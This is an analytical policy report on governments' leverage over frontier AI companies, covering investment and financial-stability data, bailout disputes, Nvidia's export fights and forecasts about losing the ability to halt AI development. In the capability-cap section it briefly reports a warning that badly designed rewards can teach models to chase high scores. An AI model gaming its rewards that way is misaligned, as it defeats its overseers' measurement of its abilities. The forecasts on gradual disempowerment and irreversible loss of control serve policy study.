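The June order cost the government little partly because it applied to one company. Suppose five equally popular models each provide $20 million of value a month. If the government stops one and 80% of its users switch to another without loss, the country loses the remaining 20% of that model's value, or $4 million a month. If it stops all five, the country loses the full $100 million, which is 25 times as much for an order covering five times as many models.

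The government could usually enforce a general rule without stopping every model. If four developers accepted an annual audit and a fifth refused, the government could suspend the fifth developer's models, and its customers would move to its rivals. Each developer would have a strong reason not to be the only one to refuse. The 2026 orders are good evidence that a government could enforce a rule this way. They are much weaker evidence of what would happen if all the developers refused together, because the government would then have to either drop the rule or suspend the whole industry's models. A united refusal seems unlikely at present, given how often the companies disagree.

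Enforcing a general rule also requires more from the government than issuing an order does. An official can stop a model on suspicion, as Anthropic says happened in June, but an agency enforcing an audit rule has to know whether a company has told the truth. The agency also needs suitable legal powers. Export controls are designed to limit who gets a technology, and the Commerce Department obtained wider promises from Anthropic only by agreeing to lift the restrictions in return. Another developer might challenge the restrictions in court instead.

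Open-weight models further limit what a government can restrict. The August framework reportedly exempts them, and a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. If a rule applied only to closed models, some developers might publish their models' weights to avoid it, though they would lose much of the revenue that makes closed models worth building.

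## Economic data: investment, markets and the prospect of rescue

A government that suspended every frontier model would put at risk the data-centre projects, share prices and loans that depend on customers continuing to pay for AI. Economic figures suggest that the AI boom adds less to current growth than many politicians believe, but that its collapse could do serious damage.

### Investment and growth

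The consultancy Capital Economics expects the hyperscalers, the companies that build the largest data centres, to spend around $800 billion in 2026, twice the previous year's total. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* gives a forecast of $1 trillion for 2027. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia University estimates all US spending on AI infrastructure this year at nearly $1.3 trillion, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Estonian broadcaster ERR.

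Much of this money leaves the country because AI companies import most of their equipment. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added only about 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025 and will add roughly the same this year, according to CBS News. That is roughly $93 billion in a $31 trillion economy. The estimate covers only investment, but the boom has also raised share prices, and people tend to spend more when their shares gain value.

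Imports matter because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. Computer equipment makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and American companies make much of it in Asia, as The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* explains. A $10 billion data centre with $7.5 billion of imported equipment would add only $2.5 billion to US GDP.

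Economists who treat imports differently reach wildly different results. Estimates of AI's share of US growth in 2025 ran from 92% down to zero. For the past year, Jonathan Pingle of the bank UBS credits AI with more than half of growth, while Federal Reserve researchers recently put the share at about 20%. (CBS News describes the 20% as a share of GDP itself, which cannot be right, since a fifth of GDP would be more than $6 trillion.)

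The Spokesman-Review reports that President Trump and his advisers took the high estimates as evidence of an economic renaissance that regulation must not impede. Fairfield's argument implies that an industry can gain structural power from a wrong estimate if officials believe it. But the administration kept opposing strict rules after economists at Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan cut their estimates to almost nothing, so it may have used the figures to justify a policy it already wanted.

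Officials weighing a safety rule need to know how much economic growth would fall if AI investment fell. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual drop in AI spending would reduce GDP growth by around 0.1 percentage points. If an audit law led companies to cancel a tenth of their AI investment, which is far more than an annual audit is likely to do, growth of 2% would fall to about 1.9%. Other businesses might offset some of that loss, because they compete with data-centre builders for chips, workers and electrical equipment. ERR reports that prices of some memory and storage components have more than quadrupled in a year.

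### Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies

AI companies make up about half of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, up from a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The Bank defines AI companies broadly, based on the holdings of AI-focused investment funds, so the figure includes firms with large businesses outside AI.

Most of this value does not belong to specialist frontier developers. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, neither it nor SpaceX was in the S&P 500, and OpenAI was still private. Alphabet and Meta are in the index and train frontier models, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

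| Company | Role in AI | Approximate value in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rents out computing power and sells software | $3.8 trillion |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | $3.6 trillion |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI, alongside its space businesses | $1.95 trillion |
| Anthropic | Trains Claude | $1.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| OpenAI | Trains GPT | $1.25 trillion, sought in a funding round |

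The first three values come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* and the last two from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Anthropic's higher figure includes shares it has not yet issued, for example to employees.

A developer can matter more to the economy than its market value suggests, because it is also a customer. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to computing power and data-centre capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a lower estimate of up to $517 billion, which covers only agreements made in the eleven months to August. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would need more than 13 years of revenue to pay $900 billion, so its suppliers are counting on very fast growth.

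Some suppliers finance their own customers. When Anthropic listed, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and other companies bought another $26 billion of its shares privately, according to *Anthropic blows past $2tn in Nasdaq debut, tops SpaceX's June listing* (2026). If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid anything. The Bank of England calls such arrangements circular financing and warns that they can distort revenue forecasts. If the customer failed, its suppliers would lose both their sales to it and their investments in it.

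### How a fall could spread

A fall in AI investment would reach many people through their pensions. Funds that track a share index buy whatever is in it, and one analytics firm expects that by the end of the year they will hold up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, which makes up about half the value of the world's listed companies, so these AI companies are about a quarter of the world total. A British saver with £100,000 in a global index fund therefore has roughly £25,000 in them, and would lose about £12,500 if their share prices halved.

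People who feel poorer spend less. Capital Economics thinks this could slow the US economy more than the lost construction would. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, likewise says AI might be keeping the United States out of recession in two ways, through spending by shareholders and investment by companies.

Lenders have a growing amount at stake in AI. The hyperscalers will more than double their bond issuance this year, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the sector, counting chipmakers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than most governments, including Britain's. Financially weaker companies are borrowing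 heavily too. In the first half of 2026, AI companies issued 41% of new US high-yield (riskier) bonds, excluding those that refinanced old debt. A lender can normally recover some of its money by selling a failed borrower's property, but a data centre that cannot run the latest chips may not sell for much.

The Bank of England has modelled a severe scenario in which investors lose confidence in AI's profits. US share prices fall 45% over six quarters, companies worldwide pay more to borrow, and UK GDP drops by 2.2 percentage points. Costlier borrowing accounts for about half of the drop in GDP and falling share prices for just over a third. The scenario assumes a slump far beyond the AI industry, because AI shares alone would have to lose 90% of their value to pull the S&P 500 down by 45%. The Bank expects British banks to withstand even this scenario.

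The Bank of England was more worried by November, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one market had become more likely to spread to others.

Governments would lose tax revenue as profits, wages and gains on shares fell, and they might have to pay more to borrow. The Bank notes that investors expect growth from AI to help governments carry their debts, and a loss of that confidence could hurt heavily indebted countries just when they needed money for a rescue. Axios' *This central bank says what the Federal Reserve won't* (2025) reports that Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, had already warned in October 2025 that share valuations were approaching those of the internet boom 25 years earlier and that a sharp correction could drag down growth.

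All this gives AI companies financial leverage only if officials think that a particular policy could start the fall. The Bank's scenario begins with disappointing profits, which could happen without any new regulation. The November midterms offered a small test. On 5 November, after the Democrats' victory, the Nasdaq 100 index of mostly technology companies fell 6.4%. Invesco's *Why the AI story may be stronger than skeptics think* attributes that week's losses partly to a fear that politicians would slow the building of data centres, and says the Nasdaq had recovered them by the middle of the following week. Invesco sells investments, so it has a reason to be optimistic, and shares fell again later in the month. The Democrats didn't retreat, and at the start of December Lau and colleagues found the party's incoming committee chairs promising investigations of AI companies and data centres.

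### The dispute over a government backstop

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. With a government guarantee, taxpayers repay the lender if the borrower cannot, so the lender accepts a lower interest rate. On $100 billion of debt, a rate of 5% instead of 8% would save OpenAI $3 billion a year.

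Friar quickly withdrew the idea after criticism. Sam Altman said the government should not guarantee or bail out companies, and that the market would deal with OpenAI if its bets were wrong. But OpenAI had written to the White House asking for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Public support for an industry's factories differs from guaranteeing one developer's debts, although OpenAI could benefit from both.

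David Sacks replied for the administration that there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and the others would replace one that failed. This is compatible with the warning he gave that month about a recession. A government can let OpenAI fail if Google and Anthropic take over its customers, but it has no such substitute if investors abandon all the developers at once.

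Private investors have since provided much of what Friar wanted from the state. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI's infrastructure, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later called this "never a commitment". Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?*. In July 2026 *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was considering a guarantee for a huge OpenAI campus in Ohio, along with $350 billion in financing for chips. Such a guarantee would spare taxpayers at first, but if OpenAI could not pay, the loss would fall on Nvidia, which the government would find much harder to abandon than OpenAI.

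Share sales also reduce the need for public money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing, and OpenAI may list in 2027. A developer with that much cash can refuse a government's money and any conditions attached to it. At the same time, a listing gives millions of voters a direct interest in the developer's share price through their savings.

#### The state as a shareholder

OpenAI and the Trump administration have also discussed a government stake in the company. According to The Decoder, Altman first suggested the idea in 2025, and the shares might go into a fund that pays citizens. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, reported in July that the stake could be 5%, but no deal appears to have followed. The government already owns shares in Intel and IBM. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable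 in shares, which would give the government voting rights and board seats.

Owning a stake in an AI company could make a government less willing to regulate it. If the state owned 5% of OpenAI and a new rule cut the company's value by $100 billion, the state would lose $5 billion on paper. It would also have a financial reason to rescue the company in a crisis. Voting rights and board seats, however, could strengthen oversight by letting officials see internal records and influence decisions without a new law. A small stake without such rights, taken just before a listing, would probably help OpenAI more than it would help a regulator.

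In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse a rescue. Preparation matters for the same reason as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials have less reason to accept a failed developer's terms if they have already planned how to move its customers and data centres to new owners.

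### Which banks could refuse in 2008

The bank rescues of 2008 show that a rescue can leave a government with more or less power, depending on whom it rescues. Britain and the United States both wanted healthy banks as well as weak ones to take public capital. If only weak banks accept, taking the money marks them as weak, and taxpayers end up owning shares mainly in the worst banks.

HSBC declined the British government's capital. It earned most of its income outside Britain, so British regulators had relatively little power over its future profits. In the United States, the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and pressed them all to accept government capital. Culpepper and Reinke argue that even the healthy banks could not refuse, because their future income depended on the American market and the officials who regulated it. American taxpayers therefore shared some of the gains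 when the banks recovered.

Woll (2016) compares several countries and offers a different explanation of the bailouts. She finds that differences in lobbying cannot explain why some rescues favoured banks more than others. Banks did best where they failed to organise, because the government then had to carry the burden of stabilising the economy. On this view, an AI industry that could not agree on how to save a failing developer might get more from the state than one with a plan ready.

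An American AI company dealing with the US government resembles the American banks more than HSBC, and may be even weaker than those banks. Britain could not shut down HSBC's business in Hong Kong, but the US government can restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, and in June it cut off customers worldwide from two of Anthropic's models. Foreign revenue offers little protection if the home government controls the exports that produce it. Smaller countries have as little leverage over an American developer as Britain had over HSBC, or less, because the developer can do without most of their markets.

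AI companies also differ from banks in what would happen if they failed:

- A bank's depositors and short-term lenders can demand their money within days. AI companies have mostly borrowed for more than ten years, which gives governments longer to respond.
- A failed bank can interrupt wages and payments across the economy. A failed developer's customers can often switch to a rival, and another company can buy its models.
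- Banks need a regulator's permission to operate and must hold capital against losses. No comparable system covers frontier developers, so a government has fewer ways to prepare for a failure or to punish a refusal.

The resemblance grows as AI debt grows. Shareholders can absorb a fall in Anthropic's share price, but losses on AI loans would fall on lenders and spread to borrowers with no connection to AI.

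### Nvidia and chip sales to China

Nvidia is the best test of whether economic importance gives a company influence, because it is both very valuable and very hard to replace. In July 2025 it controlled more than 90% of the market for the chips needed to build AI systems. Sims reports in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off* that Trump said that month he had considered breaking up the company to create competition, but had dropped the idea after learning that rivals would need years to catch up. By his own account, the difficulty of replacing Nvidia deterred him. But the break-up was never a formal policy, and Trump told the story while praising Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in front of an audience.

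Export policy provides firmer evidence. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip the company had designed for China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, travelled with Trump, testified to Congress and met the president in the Oval Office in July. Within days the administration reversed the ban, according to The New York Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. In December 2025, after Huang had lobbied for months more, it also agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

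The reversals clearly show a government abandoning a restriction that a company opposed, but they are weaker evidence of financial leverage. The ban had cost Nvidia billions of dollars, but in July 2025, before the administration changed course, Nvidia still became the first company to reach a market value of $4 trillion. The US stock market evidently did not depend on H20 sales to China. Huang argued mainly on strategic grounds that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving China would hand the market to local rivals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick added that the H20 was no longer Nvidia's fastest product. Officials could accept these arguments without fearing a loss of domestic investment.

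The approvals also had limited practical effect. Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

#### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion of diverting restricted chips to China. Officials asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, according to the official account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

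Lau and colleagues cite a less flattering New York Times report that Commerce agents had pursued the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that Commerce then handed it to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman said Commerce had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, until 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the site inspection.

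A delay occurred, and Senator Maria Cantwell says it continued despite repeated national security warnings. Nobody has shown that Nvidia caused it. Prosecutors often take over a case that may lead to criminal charges, and a company's lawyers may contact investigators for ordinary reasons. To establish obstruction, Congress would need to learn what the lawyers asked for and whether officials had planned to act sooner. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. If the holdings did, a private financial interest would explain the delay better than Nvidia's importance to the economy.

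#### The president and Nvidia's board

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as CEO during a scandal that had raised national security questions. The company lost about $1 trillion in market value over the following days. On 17 November its chairman said the board did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance then pressed the directors to reconsider, and the board voted unanimously on 22 November to reinstate him, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said the next day, as quoted in Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

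The episode shows how much Nvidia mattered to the White House, but it is not obstruction, because the government put pressure on the company. One explanation for Nvidia's importance is economic. The S&P 500 had fallen for seven days in a row, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31% on the day of the announcement, which helped to end the losing streak. If American households bore $700 billion of the $1 trillion that Nvidia had lost, and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $21 billion less, or about 0.07% of GDP. That is a small effect, but a president may worry more about a falling stock market than about its effect on GDP.

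The other explanation is personal. Trump is a friend of Huang's and had already urged him to resist pressure to leave before the resignation and the $1 trillion loss that followed. The New Republic's *Trump Successfully Begs for Jensen Huang’s Return* adds that the president's stake in Nvidia has grown greatly in the past couple of years. The history of the H20 also supports this explanation. Nvidia was already extremely valuable when the administration banned the chip in April 2025, and the administration relented only after Huang had gained influence with Trump by July.

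Anthropic's treatment fits the same pattern. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in June 2026, but the administration, which was on bad terms with it, still took its newest models off the market. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic had not yet listed its shares, so the order could not cause a visible crash in their price. Nvidia's importance to the stock market probably got Huang a hearing that the head of a smaller company would not have got, but his relationship with Trump did more to decide the result.

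Nvidia's value did not protect it from tighter rules even during the crisis. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which suggests that the White House wanted it. Megaspeed went on the Entity List the day Nvidia announced Huang's return.

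Members of both parties in Congress want to go further by adding chip controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support including restrictions. Nvidia has looked for Democratic lobbyists and promised stricter checks on where its chips go. The bill will test Nvidia's influence more than the H200 decision did, because Huang has to persuade Congress, where his friendship with the president counts for much less.

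## Forecasts: could governments lose the ability to restrain AI companies?

The disputes of 2025 and 2026 show what governments and AI companies could do to each other then. Several writers predict that governments will become less able to restrain AI companies as AI improves and spreads, perhaps permanently. They base these predictions on reasoning about technology and incentives, because nobody has yet observed the outcomes they describe.

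### Fifteen ways to lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether major governments could still halt frontier development if they decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written a study of the technical requirements for such a halt. The paper assumes a plan in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the ban, and check one another's compliance. It lists 15 developments that could make this plan very costly or impossible.

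| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | None | Existing chips become untraceable; new production becomes untraceable | Developers or states defeat chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Training becomes more efficient; new kinds of AI appear | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run by itself | None | None |
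| Politics | None | Society depends on AI or supports its development; geopolitics changes | Companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; deterrence is weak |

In the paper's one paragraph on company influence, Barnett expects developers to grow richer, lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation, and perhaps use their own models to sway the public. The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and the paper describes no procedure for assigning them.

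Rating company influence as reversible seems reasonable after the midterms, in which a well-funded industry network lost most of its competitive races. But Barnett also marks it as worsening society's dependence on AI, which is difficult to reverse. If lobbyists delayed a rule for five years, and by then hospitals and payment systems could not run without AI, voters could remove the lobbyists' allies from office, but the dependence would remain.

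Most of the 15 developments do not involve a company defying a government. For example, training is becoming more efficient, with estimates of the gain ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 1,200 after four years at the lower rate, or 28 after two years at the higher rate. Even if every known developer obeyed the law, someone else could then train the model where no inspector would look.

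Barnett also focuses mainly on halting or closely steering development, and notes that monitoring every training run may not matter for rules based on liability or reporting. Illinois could keep enforcing its audit law long after a halt became impossible.

Barnett concedes that the paper cannot identify points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early. A sceptic could object that this advice would be the same whatever the evidence showed, so the lack of a visible threshold can't count against the forecast. The advice is easier to defend than the forecast, because the first steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do, cost far less than a halt and would be useful even if no halt followed.

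### States that no longer need their citizens

Barnett asks whether governments will be able to restrain AI. Other writers doubt that they will still want to.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, run government offices and serve in the army and police. Citizens can also strike, protest or refuse orders. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen to people, even if elections continued. Companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy would make them richer still. This could happen without any AI system or company planning it.

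The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, might make things worse. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, and the state would depend on AI companies for its revenue.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this future to countries that depend on oil revenue, where the government gains little by educating its people. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil runs out and still needs some workers. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

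AI companies' financial leverage also depends on how much of a government's revenue they provide. If they provided 2%, a rule that cut their tax payments by a tenth would cost the government 0.2% of its revenue. If they provided 30%, the same rule would cost it 3%. Taxes on all companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provided about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the oil states' figures.

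Norway fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument poorly, because it is a democracy with generous public services. They also cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of just over $8,000 per person. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared losing power. So a state's revenue doesn't determine how it treats people, as long as people can threaten its rulers. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automated police and surveillance would remove that threat too.

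In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out organised resistance. Voters opposed data centres in almost every local ballot on them in 2026, which supports the objection. But these votes are a weak test, because Kulveit and colleagues forecast that resistance will fail only after AI has replaced much human work, which had not yet happened. Jedlička instead expects serious social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives.

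These forecasts only partly concern obstruction. The definition covers a case where a government drops a safety rule because it fears losing AI revenue. But if a government no longer cares whether AI harms its citizens, companies have no policy to obstruct, and researchers would find no threat, lobbying campaign or defeated bill.

### Can anyone stop?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that even people who want to slow AI down may be unable to, and that companies, countries and investors can each act in good faith and still contribute to a pace they all consider unwise. In September 2026 the heads of leading developers said that AI was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that paused would fall behind its rivals, and so would a country. Investors also have reason to resist a slowdown, because they have paid for data centres on the assumption of rapid growth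 and cannot take that money back.

They define control as a person's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the system in time, with consequences for failing to act. Someone must also have used or tested the power to stop the system. The US government used such a power against Anthropic in June, but it restricted access to finished models, which is different from stopping a company from training the next one.

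Competition between countries may also be less of an obstacle to regulation than the argument assumes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The article concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead. The estimate is uncertain, but it weakens the claim that no country can regulate first without falling behind.

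Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to begin by publishing who can stop a system, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. They do not yet ask anyone to slow down. A company could publish this information without waiting for its rivals.

### Limits proposed by the companies

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on shared limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit would be,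 who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI wants to base the limits on other evaluations and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

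Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models, with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

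| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores. He would combine several checks, including capability tests on finished models, outside auditors based at the company, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

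Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap would slow progress by roughly half at most, though Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading closed models.

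Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. A rival that kept every model below that threshold might build similar models without the law applying to it, which is an early sign of the erosion Barnett predicts.

#### A concession or a choice of yardstick?

OpenAI helped competitors judge its progress by publishing its scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting this real disadvantage. A cap also restricts whoever reaches it first, so it could hurt a leading developer more than its followers. Such a cap differs from the rules Stigler expected large companies to seek, which burden smaller rivals.

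OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a company chose the measure, reported its own score and judged its own safeguards, it would keep the technical leverage of knowing more than the regulator. OpenAI had earlier proposed an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such a body would take more power from OpenAI than the November proposal would, since that proposal leaves the role of governments open.

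Political spending is another reason for caution. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised OpenAI's earlier ideas on audits and incident reports, but pointed to OpenAI executives' role in the super PAC Leading the Future.

Anthropic's offers raise similar doubts. On the same day as OpenAI's post, Dario Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei also opposed broad preemption. Laws like these would give outsiders real power over Anthropic, unlike the company's other announcement, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic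 saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

So far the companies have offered information and promises, and have argued over which measure to use. This does not prove bad faith, because they know the most about their models, and Kaplan's technical criticism would be useful to any regulator. If an outside body could stop a training run at a time the company had not chosen, that would be much better evidence that the company had given up leverage.

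### Signs that would test the forecasts

| Sign | Position in 2026 | Would support the forecasts | Would weaken them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement time | About seven months for Claude at the Pentagon | Later replacements take longer despite preparation | Agencies switch within weeks |
| Number of suppliers | Several comparable frontier models | One developer moves far ahead | Rivals and open-weight models keep up |
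| Share of public revenue | 11.5% from all company taxes in the average OECD country (2022) | AI companies alone approach oil's share in Norway | Taxes on people remain the main source |
| Enforcement | EU regulators are questioning developers; Illinois audits start in 2028 | Regulators find violations but drop the cases | Developers change their conduct after penalties |
| Computing power needed for training | Under 10²⁶ operations for most Claude models released in 2026 | Small, untracked sites can train leading models | Leading models still need large data centres |

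The first evidence of whether governments can restrain AI companies will probably come from enforcement, because the EU already has the power to fine developers. The companies' share of tax revenue may grow too late to serve as a warning. They can influence policy long before that share is large, and once it is, governments might find it hard to reduce their dependence.

The number of suppliers can also be a misleading measure of dependence, because a government could find it easier each year to replace any one company but harder to do without the whole industry. Officials could check for this by having an agency work without any AI model for one week each year and tracking whether that gets harder.
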